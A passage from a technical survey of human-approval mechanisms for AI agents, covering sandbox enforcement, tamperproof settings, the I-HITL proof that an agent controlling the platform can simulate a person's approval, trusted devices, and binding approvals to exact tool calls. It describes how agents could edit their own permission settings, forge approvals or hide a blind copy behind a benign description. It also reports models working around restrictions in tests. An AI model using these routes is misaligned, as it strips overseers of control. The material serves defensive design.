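| Single file operation | Rename a temporary file in `.git/objects` to a long code | Almost all the meaning |
| Net change | Nine new or changed files inside `.git` | What the commit contains |
| Decoded change | Commit to the main branch: one line changed in `src/billing/tax.py` | Why the agent made the change |

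The decoded version is the best question to show the approver, but producing it requires software that understands Git's storage format. Databases, office documents and web services would each need their own decoder. The approver relies on each decoder to describe the change correctly, so every decoder becomes part of the trusted computing base and makes the whole mechanism larger and harder to verify.

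Approval prompts can be easier to read when they come from the file system rather than the agent software. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found that approval prompts often showed commands whose effects users couldn't judge. For a simple text replacement, Codex produced a long command with its own error handling. Prompts from the researchers' file system, YoloFS, name the operation and the file, as in "Read ~/.ssh/id_rsa?" (a private key). YoloFS also stages changes and shows the user the net result at the end of a session. In one example, it reduces six system calls to a moved folder with one file deleted and another modified.

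On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 user interactions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about as often. A low-level question works well when the user already understands what the file name or web address refers to, which is true for a private key but not for a Git object. YoloFS covers only files and depends on a hook in the harness to send it commands.

Some rules also depend on facts the kernel doesn't have. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files that 64 software projects give to coding agents. Of 1,127 rules about things a system could observe, such as commands or file contents, only 26.4 per cent could be enforced from their text alone. For example, enforcing "Do not update dependencies without approval" requires knowing what the user has approved in the current session.

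Several designs therefore combine information from both levels. In ActPlane, the agent turns project instructions into precise rules, and the kernel enforces them. When a command is blocked, the agent receives a reason, such as a reminder to run the tests first, whereas an ordinary sandbox returns only a permission error. ActPlane added 1.9 per cent to the running time of agent workloads and up to 8.4 per cent to the time taken to compile a kernel. A rule that matches a program by name still misses a different program with the same effect. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes evaluating the agent's intent at the tool call and working out which system calls the tool should need. The kernel would then block any others.

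However, information from the agent's side can be misleading. Attacks on AgentBouncer succeeded 14.12 per cent of the time when the attacker had altered the task description, compared with 7.06 per cent otherwise, although mostly in cases that were not clearly harmful. An approval prompt should therefore present the observed effect as fact and the agent's explanation as a claim.

### What remains outside

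A boundary check can hold a request, but it can't control what the recipient does with it. *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for controlling agents' permissions, says that "mediation has endpoints": once a remote service, tool server or model provider has received data, the system's protection no longer covers how that data is handled. For example, if an agent pushes code to a company's repository, the repository may automatically install that code on a public website, but the check covers only the push. An approver can judge the push properly only if someone has recorded what it will trigger.

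Kairos decrypts and logs traffic with the model provider but always releases it, because an agent with a remote model can't work without that connection. Anything the agent reads may therefore reach the provider without an approval. Running the model inside the microVM would remove this exception. If the provider runs tools on its own servers, such as a web search, their effects never cross the user's boundary.

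All three systems also depend on the agent being unable to break out of its sandbox. Kairos gives the agent a separate kernel, so an agent that took over that kernel would still be inside the virtual machine. AgentBouncer and Tether rely on the kernel that handles the agent's system calls, and a serious flaw in it could defeat their checks. Anderson objected that GCOS III was too large to test exhaustively, and the same objection applies to a modern kernel. Kairos reduces this problem, but it still needs the host and the virtual machine software to work correctly.

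## What stops the agent from changing the check or answering for the person?

Anderson's second requirement is that the mechanism be tamperproof. An approval system must therefore protect the gate, its settings, and the channel that carries the person's answer. Otherwise the agent could remove the prompt by editing the settings, or approve its own action by sending the answer. Current coding agents guard their settings with special rules for certain files, but these rules work only when the harness detects the write. The answer is harder to protect. If every message between the person and the gate passes through a computer that the agent controls, no protocol can keep the agent from answering for the person, so the person needs a device or place that the agent cannot control.

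The problem can arise without an attacker. According to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had mostly worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

### Protecting the gate's settings

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge et al., 2026) describes a web-based system in which scientists use coding agents to build and run computations on shared clusters. Studio has three levels of autonomy. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes, and the user applies them. At "approve", the default, the agent edits files and runs commands but needs the user's confirmation for riskier steps. At "autopilot", the agent acts without confirmation, but the developers have not yet moved any class of action to that level.

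By default, the agent can edit files freely inside the user's workflow and data directories. A write anywhere else in the home directory always requires approval, because it could change the agent's permissions by altering a shell profile or the agent's own configuration. A shell profile is a script that runs whenever a terminal session starts and can set options for the agent, so one edit could affect the prompts in every later session. Studio also requires approval each time the agent submits a workflow to the cluster, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands.

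This rule has the safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. It covers even configuration files that nobody thought of, as long as they are outside the directories where the agent may write. But coding agents also read settings from the project folder, where the agent has to work.

Claude Code handles that case with a list of protected paths. Allow rules in the settings files cannot approve writes to these paths in advance, because the harness checks the path before it reads the rules. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, the list includes shell profiles, the folders with Claude Code's own settings, the local copy of an organisation's central settings, the file that names a project's MCP servers, and any folder from which the user has loaded a plugin for the session. A project's settings files, including those in a downloaded repository, also can't start a session in the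 mode that skips prompts or the mode in which a model reviews actions.

A model often decides whether to approve these writes. Since version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, including Enterprise, start with a model as the reviewer. That model normally reviews writes to protected paths too, but it cannot approve them in a session started with the "restricted" option. When a prompt about a settings folder does reach the user, it can include an option to allow all edits there for the rest of the session, which gives standing approval for changes to part of the approval check itself. The mode that skips prompts also skips these, but an organisation's administrators can disable that mode.

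Injected text alone can't change any of this. Anthropic points out that the harness enforces the permission rules, so instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. The weak point is a write inside a script, as with the harness's other file rules.

Studio has this weakness too, because it relies on the permission mechanism built into each coding agent. All agent processes run under the user's own account. This lets the facility trace every job to a person, but the operating system also lets the agent edit the shell profile just as the user can. The case studies include a repair in which the agent rebuilt broken software images with the user's approval, but they did not test whether an agent could change its own settings without approval.

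A stronger arrangement keeps the settings where the agent's process cannot write to them. Kairos does this by placing its monitor outside the agent's virtual machine. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, put the policy, the credentials and the stored approvals on a separate gateway machine. They consider any approval function that runs in the agent's own process to be inherently within the agent's reach.

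### When the agent controls the person's computer

A gate with well-protected settings still opens if it accepts a forged "yes". Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026), in *I-HITL*, work out when a gate can distinguish a person's approval from one that the agent produced. The abbreviation stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop". Their model has three parties and an optional fourth:

- The human decides whether to approve an action.
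- The platform is the computer that runs the agent and that the human uses to communicate. The agent controls it completely.
- The service, typically a remote server such as a bank's, holds the action until it has proof of approval. It is honest and carries out exactly what the human approved.
- The trusted entity is honest and outside the agent's control. It may be secure hardware attached to the platform, a device the human carries, or a place such as a bank branch.

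Complete control of the platform is a strong assumption. Breckenridge and colleagues defend it by pointing out that people are integrating agents into all kinds of computing platforms. The human cannot reach the service directly, so every message between them passes through the platform or the trusted entity. Each channel has one of four labels, depending on what the adversary can do to the messages on it:

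| Label | Can the adversary read messages? | Can the adversary forge messages? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

The adversary can also block or delay messages on any channel, so no protocol can guarantee that a genuine approval arrives. The aim is only to keep false approvals from being accepted.

An approval protocol begins with enrolment, in which the service obtains a verification key, vk, for checking later approvals. To approve a message m, such as "pay Ana 50 dollars", the parties then exchange messages until the service has a proof, π. A function Verify(vk, m, π) returns 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise. The protocol needs two properties:

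1. Completeness: if everyone follows the protocol, the adversary does not interfere and the human approves m, the service accepts.
2. Approval-binding: whatever the adversary does, Verify(vk, m, π) = 1 only if the human received a request for m and approved it.

A protocol needs both approval-binding and completeness, because a service that rejects everything satisfies the first and one that accepts everything satisfies the second. The adversary is already active during enrolment, so a protocol also fails if the agent can register its own key.

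### Why no protocol works through the platform alone

Suppose there is no trusted entity, so that everything between the human and the service passes through the platform. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that no complete protocol is then approval-binding. Their proof adapts an earlier result about communication between people and servers, and it works by simulation:

1. The agent runs a program on the platform that contains a copy of the human's part in the protocol.
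2. During enrolment, the platform passes every message meant for the human to the copy, and treats the copy's replies as the human's.
3. The agent starts an approval of some message m and has the copy answer "yes".
4. All of the service's channels lead to the platform, so the service receives exactly what it would have received if a real person had approved m.
5. By completeness, the service must accept in that honest case. It can't distinguish the two cases, so it accepts here too, although the real human never received a request.

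The agent's copy of the person only has to follow the steps that the protocol prescribes for someone who has decided to approve, so it doesn't need to imitate the person's judgement. The agent can write this copy because the person starts with no secret and learns everything through channels the agent can read. Giving the person harder steps wouldn't help, because the proof holds even if the person can do arbitrary computation.

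A secret the person and the bank agreed on at a branch would prevent the simulation, but the branch would then be a trusted entity. A one-time code sent by email doesn't prevent it if the agent can read the mailbox. The same applies to approval requests in a chat app, such as those SemaClaw sends through Telegram, if the agent can use the person's account.

The theorem applies to a terminal prompt when the agent controls the software that displays the prompt and receives the keystroke. If the harness and operating system are intact and the agent can act only through tool calls, it doesn't control that software, so the theorem doesn't apply.

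### What a trusted entity has to provide

Adding a trusted device is not enough by itself, because the agent might impersonate the person to the device or the device to the service. The main theorem in the paper, Theorem 7, states that a complete and approval-binding protocol exists if and only if both of these conditions hold:

1. Between the human and the trusted entity, either the trusted entity can show the human something the agent cannot read, or the human can send it something the agent cannot forge.
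2. Between the service and the trusted entity, either the service can send the trusted entity something the agent cannot read, or the trusted entity can send the service something the agent cannot forge.

Each condition requires either a channel labelled confidential or secure in the first direction it names, or one labelled authentic or secure in the second. If the first condition fails, the agent can run a copy of the human and feed the copy's answers to the device. If the second fails, the agent can also run a copy of the device, and the service enrols a key that the agent made.

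To show that the conditions are sufficient, Breckenridge and colleagues give two ways to enrol and two ways to approve, and any pair of them works. Consider a small device whose screen the agent can't read and whose messages to the service the agent can't forge. At enrolment, the device creates a signing key, keeps it secret, and sends the matching verification key to the service. The human can then approve a payment by code:

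1. The service sends "pay Ana 50 dollars" to the device through the platform.
2. The device picks a new random code, say 481926, stores it with the message, and shows both on its screen.
3. If the human agrees, they type the message and the code into the platform, which forwards them to the device.
4. The device checks that the message and code match its record, signs the message, and sends the signature to the service through the platform.
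5. The service checks the signature with the verification key and makes the payment.

The agent can read what the human types in step 3, but the code works only for the message stored with it. If the agent changes the payee in step 1, the device shows the changed payee and the human can decline. If the agent displays a false request with its own code, that code does not match any in the device's record. The agent can block the payment, but it cannot obtain a signature on a message that the human did not approve.

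The proof assumes that nobody can guess a code. A random six-digit code gives an attacker one chance in a million per guess, so a real device should use longer codes or limit attempts. The proof also ignores replay, in which the agent reuses an old signature to pay Ana a second time. A deployment can prevent this by putting a unique number in each message.

### Which devices qualify

The second condition depends on the key in the device and what the device can prove about it. A key is attested if the device can show that it generated the key itself, using a certificate that traces back to the maker of the device or its operating system. A key is extractable if the human can get it out of the device, for example by writing down the recovery phrase of a cryptocurrency wallet. Breckenridge and colleagues call a key "encumbered" if the human cannot let the agent use it in the device's place.

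| Key | Second condition if the human is honest | Second condition if the human tries to delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Unattested and extractable | Fails | Fails |
| Unattested and encumbered | Fails | Fails |
| Attested and extractable | Holds | Fails |
| Attested and encumbered | Holds | Holds |

Without attestation, the service can't distinguish the device's key from one that the agent generated. An attested key that the human can extract is safe only as long as the human keeps it secret.

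The two columns correspond to the weak and strong forms of I-HITL. Both conditions of the theorem hold in the weak form if the human is honest, and in the strong form even if the human tries to hand approvals over to the agent, out of laziness or to blame the agent later. A bank that protects customers from their own agents may need only the weak form, but a regulator that requires a person to approve certain decisions needs the strong form, because the weak form gives no evidence that the person did so. Under the strong form, someone can still approve a harmful action but can't plausibly claim that the agent approved it.

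The first condition depends on the display and the input. A physical button carries one bit, so pressing it shows that the human agreed but not what they agreed to. It satisfies the condition only if the request appears on a display that the agent can't falsify. An ordinary touchscreen is a poor input if the agent runs on the same device, because the accessibility tools that phone agents commonly use can read the screen and tap it.

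Few existing products meet both conditions:

| Device or method | Form of I-HITL | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wultra Talisman, a USB token with a screen and keypad | Strong | It shows the action, and its attested key cannot leave it |
| Ledger hardware wallet with a purpose-built app | Strong | The same, with buttons or a touchscreen that secure hardware controls |
| Bank card reader with a card | Weak | The human can leave the card in a connected reader and share the PIN |
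| Security key without a screen | Neither | The human cannot see what the key signs |
| Push-approval app, such as Duo Mobile | Neither | The service gets no proof that the genuine app holds the key |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Neither | The platform displays the shared secret at enrolment |
| Code by text message or email | Neither | The code may be readable by the agent and there is no key to attest |

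The card reader's key is unattested in the usual sense, but the reader still qualifies for the weak form because the bank writes the key into the card and delivers the card outside the platform. A method marked "Neither" can still be useful, since the label describes only what a service can verify. A service could get the strong form on Android if it trusted Duo to check devices, display requests correctly and report answers honestly, but it could not verify any of this itself or prove it to anyone else.

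### Countersign

Breckenridge and colleagues built a prototype, Countersign, for Android phones, iPhones and Ledger wallets. On Android, the phone creates a signing key in secure hardware at enrolment and sends the service the verification key with a certificate chain that leads to Google. The certificate identifies the app that created the signing key and shows that the key can't leave the hardware and that each use requires a fingerprint or other biometric check.

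To approve an action, the human reads it in the app and gives a fingerprint, and the phone signs the exact text on the screen. With every approval, the service receives a fresh verdict from Google that the app is genuine and the operating system is unmodified. The app prevents other apps from drawing over the request. The secure hardware confirms the fingerprint but has no record of what the screen showed, so the phone's operating system is relied on to link the two and is part of the trusted computing base.

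A Ledger wallet avoids this dependence because it is a separate device with its own screen, and the agent cannot run code on it, but the user has to buy one. The iPhone version achieves the strong form only if the operating system is intact, which Apple's attestation does not cover. On all three, a user who loses the device must enrol a new one. Backing up the key would make it extractable and reduce the system to the weak form.

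The core logic takes only about 1,000 lines for the service and 150 for each app, and all three versions worked end to end on real devices. Breckenridge and colleagues do not address whether people read the requests, and they assume that nobody builds a machine to press the button for the agent.

Countersign protects only actions that a separate service carries out. If the agent controls a laptop, it can delete the laptop's files without sending anyone a request. To protect local files the same way, an operator would have to put them behind a local service isolated from the agent. Kairos works roughly like this, with its monitor acting as the service. With this setup, the same computer might also be able to display a trustworthy prompt, so the person wouldn't need a phone or wallet.

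### Does a second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues tested almost exactly that alternative, and their result seems to contradict the theorem. Their gateway, ASU, builds a description of each action from the tool call itself and displays it on the user's phone. The phone signs the approval with a passkey, a key pair used in place of a password. In a second mode, "host-confirm", trusted code shows the same description on the agent's host, without a second device or a signature.

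The two modes, ASU and host-confirm, gave the same result in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and simulated approver, and in every comparison on the AgentDojo benchmark. The three exceptions arose from ASU's "allow similar" option, which host-confirm lacked, and not from the phone. The option reduced the attack success rate from 20 per cent to zero with one kind of simulated approver. With a careless approver, whose single approval also covered later actions, it raised the rate from 30 to 70 per cent. Kodathala and colleagues concluded that the second device added nothing measurable.

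Their experiments compromised the agent but never the host's display, which they say is why a trusted confirmation on the host was as good as a phone "by construction". The trusted code on the host served as the theorem's trusted entity. The theorem requires something outside the agent's control, but not a second device, since Breckenridge and colleagues allow for hardware attached to the platform. If the agent did control the host's display and input, host-confirm would have no trusted entity left and the impossibility result would apply. Kodathala and colleagues likewise list independence from the agent as a property that host-confirm loses when the host is compromised.

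Whether the agent controls the host therefore fully explains the measured result, but the papers also differ in other ways, including how they handle enrolment. In *I-HITL* the agent may interfere with enrolment, and attestation has to expose a false key. ASU instead requires a one-time token that reaches the user through a channel the agent does not control, and its proofs assume that only the phone's owner can enrol the first key. When Kodathala and colleagues dropped that assumption from their formal model, the agent could enrol first and approve its own actions.

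The papers also make different assumptions about the person and the display. Kodathala and colleagues assume an honest user who may be inattentive, so they don't consider someone who gives the enrolment token to the agent. Passkeys don't show what they sign, so the proofs also assume that the web page on the phone displays the right request. Countersign gives the service evidence about the app that displays the request, at least on Android. By *I-HITL*'s standards, ASU would therefore reach the weak form at best, even though it uses a second device.

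Using a phone also helps even if the host is not compromised, because the passkey's signature lets an outsider verify who approved an action, whereas host-confirm leaves no signature. Secure hardware in the host could in principle supply one, so the advantage comes more from the protected key than from the separate device. Neither paper tested whether people read requests more carefully on a phone.

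How much a second device helps depends on what the agent can do on the computer where the prompt appears. A coding agent confined to a virtual machine can't reach a prompt on the host unless it escapes, so moving the prompt to a phone adds protection only against an escape. An agent with permission to operate the whole desktop can click "allow" on an ordinary prompt without breaking into anything, so a separate device makes a large difference. The phone loses that advantage if the user also lets an agent operate it, unless approval requires a fingerprint or some other input that software cannot supply.

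## Does an approval cover exactly the action that then runs?

The wrong action can still run even when a gate runs before every action, sits beyond the agent's reach and accepts only a genuine "yes". Suppose the email-summary agent asks to send its summary to a colleague, and the user clicks "allow". The user has approved a sentence on a screen, but the action that runs is a tool call with a list of recipients, a subject, a body and perhaps a blind copy to somebody else. If nothing links the approved sentence to that specific call, the click authorises whatever call comes next.

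An approval can fail to match the action that runs in several ways. If the agent writes the description, the person approves the agent's account of the call rather than the call itself. If the approval names only a tool, such as "allow the mail tool", it covers any arguments, and if it names only a session, it covers calls that the model has not written yet. Effect binding means that an approval is valid only for the exact action shown to the approver. It corresponds to the second condition for complete mediation in the first section.

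Software can have effect binding on one interface and lack it on another. *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for the open-source content management system TYPO3, describes an agent feature in which a person reviews the agent's pending step. One interface used a digest, a short fingerprint of the step the reviewer had seen, to detect an out-of-date review. A second interface, the Tool Playground, supplied no digest, so approvals given there lacked this protection.

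### The precedent in payments

Banks had to solve the same problem for online payments. A one-time code shows that somebody has the customer's phone, but by itself it could approve any payment. Article 5 of *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of the European rules on payment security, therefore requires "dynamic linking". The provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee, generate a code specific to both, and accept the code only for that amount and payee.

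Kodathala and colleagues use this rule as the template for approving an agent's actions. Payee and amount describe a payment fairly well, but an email or a shell command has many more fields that matter. They tested a display that showed only payee and amount, as a bank would, while the software still held every argument fixed. With a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks details, 20 per cent of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded, compared with 6 per cent when the display showed the whole call. The difference came from email subjects, bodies and extra recipients that were not on the screen.

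### Seven properties of an approval

Kodathala and colleagues break the requirement into seven properties:

- **P1, agent independence:** The agent cannot read, forge, answer, disguise or reuse the approval.
- **P2, effect binding:** The action that runs is the one the person approved, and the person's signature covers it.
- **P3, freshness and single use:** Each approval expires and causes at most one execution.
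- **P4, trusted rendering:** Trusted code draws the request from the call itself, marks any text from the agent as untrusted, and never displays two different actions identically.
- **P5, non-repudiation:** An outsider who has only the user's public key can verify that the user's device signed this action.
- **P6, scope integrity:** A standing permission covers only actions that match what the user approved, apart from fields the user left open within a limit, and only for a set time and number of uses.
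- **P7, flood resistance:** The agent cannot obtain a "yes" by sending a large number of requests.

The impossibility theorem in the previous section concerns P1. P2 applies after the person has answered, and P4 applies while the person is reading.

In simulated trials where the action changed after approval, an approval that named only the run or session let the changed action through every time, and the ASU gateway never did. Binding an approval to an exact action doesn't help if the person approved a false description of it. In a test where the agent described the user's own request while making a different call, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent wrote the description and 3 per cent when ASU derived it from the call.

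The 3 per cent figure is for a simulated approver who compares the displayed action with the task. ASU also displays the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. When the simulated approver believed the explanation anyway, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded against ASU too, and removing the box reduced that to 5 per cent. The approvers were all simulated, and the rates at which they miss things are assumptions. The result for P2 is more reliable than the result for P4 because it doesn't depend on how carefully anyone reads.

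### How ASU ties the approval to the call

ASU carries out the agent's consequential actions itself. An action that needs approval goes through seven steps:

1. The agent sends a tool call to the gateway and may add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway converts the call into a canonical descriptor, a standard form in which equivalent ways of writing the call look the same. For example, it makes file paths absolute and puts email addresses in lower case. It leaves the agent's explanation out.
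3. The gateway computes the descriptor's digest with SHA-256, a function whose output changes if any character of the input changes.
4. The gateway stores the descriptor and gives the agent only an identifier for the pending approval.
5. The user's phone loads a page directly from the gateway, where trusted code draws an approval card from the descriptor.
6. If the user agrees, the phone's passkey signs a challenge that includes the digest.
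7. The agent repeats its request with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored descriptor.

For a tool call q, the descriptor is Δ = Canon(q), its digest is h = H(Δ), and the challenge is c = H(h, id, n, g). Here H is SHA-256, id identifies the approval, n is a random number that the gateway uses only once, and g is the digest of any standing permission the user grants at the same time. The gateway puts each part in a labelled field before hashing, so different combinations of values can't produce the same hash input.

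Because the gateway executes the stored call, the agent cannot supply a different one in step 7. If the agent resends the arguments and their digest differs, the gateway runs nothing. The gateway also marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous retries can't both succeed. A formal proof shows, under stated assumptions, that each approval is bound to its call and can be used only once.

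The canonical form has to be strict to be useful. Each tool has a fixed list of typed arguments, and the gateway rejects a call with any argument not on the list, because an unknown field could change what the tool does. A call may contain only one amount and one currency. Tools without such a list always need approval, and the card flags them. Somebody has to write the list for each tool, which is easy for a payment tool but hard for a shell.

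Kodathala and colleagues illustrate the card with an email. The user asks the agent to send `report.txt` to boss@example.test with the subject "Weekly report". The agent, which an attacker has compromised, prepares that email but adds a blind copy to a second address.

| Part of the request | When the agent writes the request | When the gateway draws it from the call |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | The boss | The boss and collector@example.test, both in the title |
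| Warning | None | The call has two recipients |
| Arguments | The file and the subject | Every argument with its value and type, including the blind copy |
| Origin | Not shown | The user's turn, marked as the agent's unverified assertion |
| Agent's explanation | The entire request | A separate box marked untrusted |

The agent's version is accurate except that it omits the copy, so even a careful approver finds nothing wrong with it. All 15 language models that judged both versions approved the agent's and refused the gateway's.

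The card must also prevent the contents of a call from misleading the reader. ASU makes invisible characters visible, shortens long values but provides a control to expand them, and separates argument names chosen by the agent from the gateway's own labels. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the signed payment instruction identifies the payee by a unique code, but the sample card displays a name that the merchant chose. Two different payees can therefore look alike, so the example satisfies P2 but not P4.

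### When the arguments stay the same but their meaning changes

Identical arguments produce the same effect only if the things they refer to haven't changed. Suppose a person approves sending `report.txt` at 2:00 and the agent rewrites the file at 2:05. A digest of the file name alone would still match. ASU's descriptor records the tool, arguments, targets, identities and times, but has no field for the contents of a file named in an argument.

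*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker, a separate program that performs operations for a confined coding agent. The broker ties each approval to the underlying object, so if the agent asks to read `config.txt` but that name leads to `.env`, a file that often holds passwords, the reviewer gets a request to read `.env`. When the agent uses the approval, the broker works out the operation again and compares it with the approved one. They no longer match if someone has replaced the file or staged different content for an approved commit. Each approval can be used once, within ten minutes, and only for the same tool in the same sandbox.

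Records on a server can change in the same way. *LEANGUARD* (2026) ties the user's consent to the action, its arguments, the resource, the details on the screen, and a digest of the server data the permission depends on. If a customer confirms a refund and the order's status then changes, the old confirmation no longer authorises the refund. The system also records a reservation before it calls the tool, then success, failure or an unknown outcome afterwards. The reservation helps limit an approval to a single use, because a payment request that times out may still have gone through and later decisions need to allow for that.

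UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, applies the idea to a program that publishes a make-up quiz. The approval fixes the student, the opening and closing times and a digest of the questions. It also lists preconditions, such as the student not having attempted the quiz, and expires after 15 minutes. The program rechecks the preconditions just before publishing, and if one has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

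This kind of binding can be too strict. A busy repository may change every few minutes, so an approval tied to its entire state would often lapse before anyone used it. The approval should depend on the facts that could have changed the person's answer, and the designer has to choose them for each kind of action. For a merge, these would include the proposed code and the state of the branch it goes into, but not a comment on an unrelated issue.

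*Guarded Commits* (2026) uses merging into a protected branch as its example of an irreversible action. The design records the person's decision inside the workflow and, before the merge, checks the recorded path to confirm that an approval covered that merge. If a separate system handles approvals, as in many production deployments, the workflow's log may record the outcome but not the evidence the person reviewed, so an auditor could be unable to tell what the person approved.

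*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to a forbidden result, which a person who approves them one at a time will not notice. Using a digest to bind each approval to an exact action does not solve this problem. The paper proposes a ledger that traces how earlier actions feed into the pending one and shows their combined consequence in the approval request. The approval still covers one exact action, but the person has the context to judge it.

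### What ten agent runtimes do

Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten runtimes, the libraries and programs that developers use to run agents. They ran nine with a stand-in for the model and examined the released code of the tenth, the personal agent OpenClaw. They could measure effect binding in eight approval mechanisms.

A mechanism passed if the approved action stayed fixed even when another program could resume the paused run or write to its saved state. It partly passed if programs that resume the run could not change the action but programs that write to the saved state could. Changes by the approver did not count as failures. Wang and colleagues note that LangChain, for example, lets a user edit an action's parameters before approving it.

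| Approval mechanism | Is the approved action fixed? | Does the approval work only once? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Only relative to the run's saved state |
| AutoGen, approval of code | Yes | Yes |
| MCP Python SDK | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK | In part | Only relative to the run's saved state |
| LangGraph | No | Only relative to the run's saved state |
| Agno | No | Only relative to the run's saved state |
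| Pydantic AI | No | Only relative to the run's saved state |
| CrewAI, approval hook | No, though the gap is minor | Yes |

The four mechanisms that failed don't tie an approval to specific arguments. When the run resumes, the runtime takes the arguments from its saved state, a message history that the caller supplies, or the output of a later hook, and it has no record of the approved arguments to compare them with. Agno 3.1.3, the newest release tested, stopped an approval from working twice for the same call but still didn't tie the approval to the call's arguments.

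Five mechanisms enforce single use by marking the approval as used only in the run's own saved state, so restoring an earlier copy of that state also restores the unused approval. Even without an attacker, a program that crashes just after making a payment and recovers from a copy saved just before it may pay twice on one approval. The approval needs its own identifier and expiry, and a record of its use that survives the recovery.

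In a design document from OpenClaw, a durable record owned by the gateway replaces approvals held in a single process. Several interfaces can display the same request, but only the first answer counts, and later conflicting answers have no effect. A restart or a timeout is treated as a refusal.

None of the runtimes produced an approval record that a third party could verify, according to the researchers' reading of their interfaces. Most store a plain flag, which anyone with access to the storage could have set. Before the change in *ADR-132*, TYPO3's agent feature logged a warning and carried on if it could not store the approval, so a destructive call could run with no record of who had allowed it. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual proposal to the IETF and not a standard, would have a named approver sign the exact action with a key only they hold. Anyone could then verify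 the receipt offline, without trusting the operator's logs.

A system can pass the binding test and still show the user a misleading prompt. The MCP SDK passed because the arguments stay on the server, where the client can't change them. But the server also writes the question that the user answers, and the SDK forwards it unchanged, so the user can see the same question for two different payments.

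The audit covers each runtime's documented approval feature, and a careful team can add what that feature lacks. The gaps in binding are dangerous only where the agent or another untrusted party can reach the saved state, the message history, the interface for resuming runs or a later hook. The researchers also wrote test procedures for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor but did not run them. The audit is good evidence that developers can't assume an approval feature binds each approval to the exact action, but weak evidence about how often deployed agents run something the user did not approve.

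### Microsoft's action-bound approvals

The design of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is much closer to ASU's. The project accepted its specification, *ADR 0030*, in June 2026, and Kodathala and colleagues rate it the strongest third-party design they tested. They acknowledge that ASU uses essentially the same constructions for its descriptor, single use and log. The main differences are in the parts that Microsoft leaves to the host, the application that includes the toolkit.

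| Property | ASU | ADR 0030 |
|---|---|---|
| P1, agent independence | The user answers on a phone | Left to the host |
| P2, effect binding | The signature covers a digest of the call | The approval covers a digest of the action, without the approver's signature |
| P3, single use | The gateway uses up the approval at execution | The toolkit does the same |
| P4, trusted rendering | The gateway draws the card | Left to the host |
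| P5, non-repudiation | An outsider can verify the passkey's signature | A log that links its entries by digest, without the approver's signature |
| P6, scope integrity | Standing permissions have limits | No standing permissions to test |
| P7, flood resistance | The gateway limits requests | Left to the host |

If an action changes after approval, the digests no longer match and the toolkit does not run it. The toolkit also does not accept a language model's output as a human approval. A company that adopts ADR 0030 therefore gets dependable binding between approvals and actions, but still has to build a trustworthy approval prompt. If its application lets the agent write the description, the toolkit will run the approved call with the blind copy even if the description omits it.

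The tests also found a small problem with decimals. The toolkit writes them in Python's format instead of that of the standard it otherwise follows, so three of five sample numbers would produce a different digest in a verifier written in another language. This fails closed, because the verifier would refuse a valid approval. Exact binding requires every component to write the same action, including its numbers, in the same way.

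### Standing rules as remembered decisions

A standing rule deliberately departs from effect binding, since it lets later calls run without anyone having seen them. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of this kind of remembered check. Bui draws nearly the opposite lesson from building OpenDev and calls it critical that such rules survive a restart, because users who must approve the same operations in every session grow tired of it and switch to approving everything, which defeats the whole system.

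Bui's argument is plausible, but it comes from design experience, and Bui did not measure how users behaved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, supports the premise. Participants described giving up on reviewing what agents had done because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. The study also warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure more than real preference. That warning also applies to saved rules, because a tired user may click "always allow" to stop the prompts, and the rule stays in force after the user is no longer tired.

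Saltzer and Schroeder accepted saving the result of a permission check, as long as the saved result was updated whenever authority changed. Many saved approval rules contain too little information to be updated this way. For instance, a saved Codex rule keeps the start of the approved command but not the task, project or reason behind it, according to *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026).

Existing products differ widely in how much a saved approval rule covers. Bui describes rules in OpenDev that match an exact command, a prefix or a pattern. A rule for the prefix "git" covers both `git status`, which only reads, and `git push`, which sends code to a server. Project rules take priority over the user's general rules, and no saved rule can override OpenDev's built-in refusals of certain destructive commands. *Harness Engineering* (2026) explains that OpenCode uses a dictionary of about 130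 entries to decide how many words of a command a rule should keep. For Git it keeps two, so permission for `git commit` doesn't extend to `git push`. OpenClaw's rules are narrower still, because they record the full arguments and the working directory.

ASU's standing permissions, which it calls grants, are the strictest of these. The gateway builds each grant from the call the user has just approved. Every argument stays fixed except an amount, which has a cap, and free text, which has a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses can never vary. The grant applies to one tool in one session and has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a cap on the total amount.

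Such limits make it possible to calculate the worst outcome. If the user approves a payment of a₀ to Ana and allows n similar ones, the later payments can total at most n × a₀, all to Ana. With a₀ = 50 dollars and n = 3, that is 150 dollars, or less if the total cap is lower. A rule that allows every call to the payment tool has no such bound. To limit small actions that add up, ASU by default also requires a new approval once a user has made five actions or spent 200 dollars within ten minutes, not counting reads and regardless of existing grants.

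A grant that ends with the session would not satisfy Bui, though, since a developer who runs the same tests every morning would have to approve them every morning. A rule could meet both concerns if its limits followed the kind of effect:

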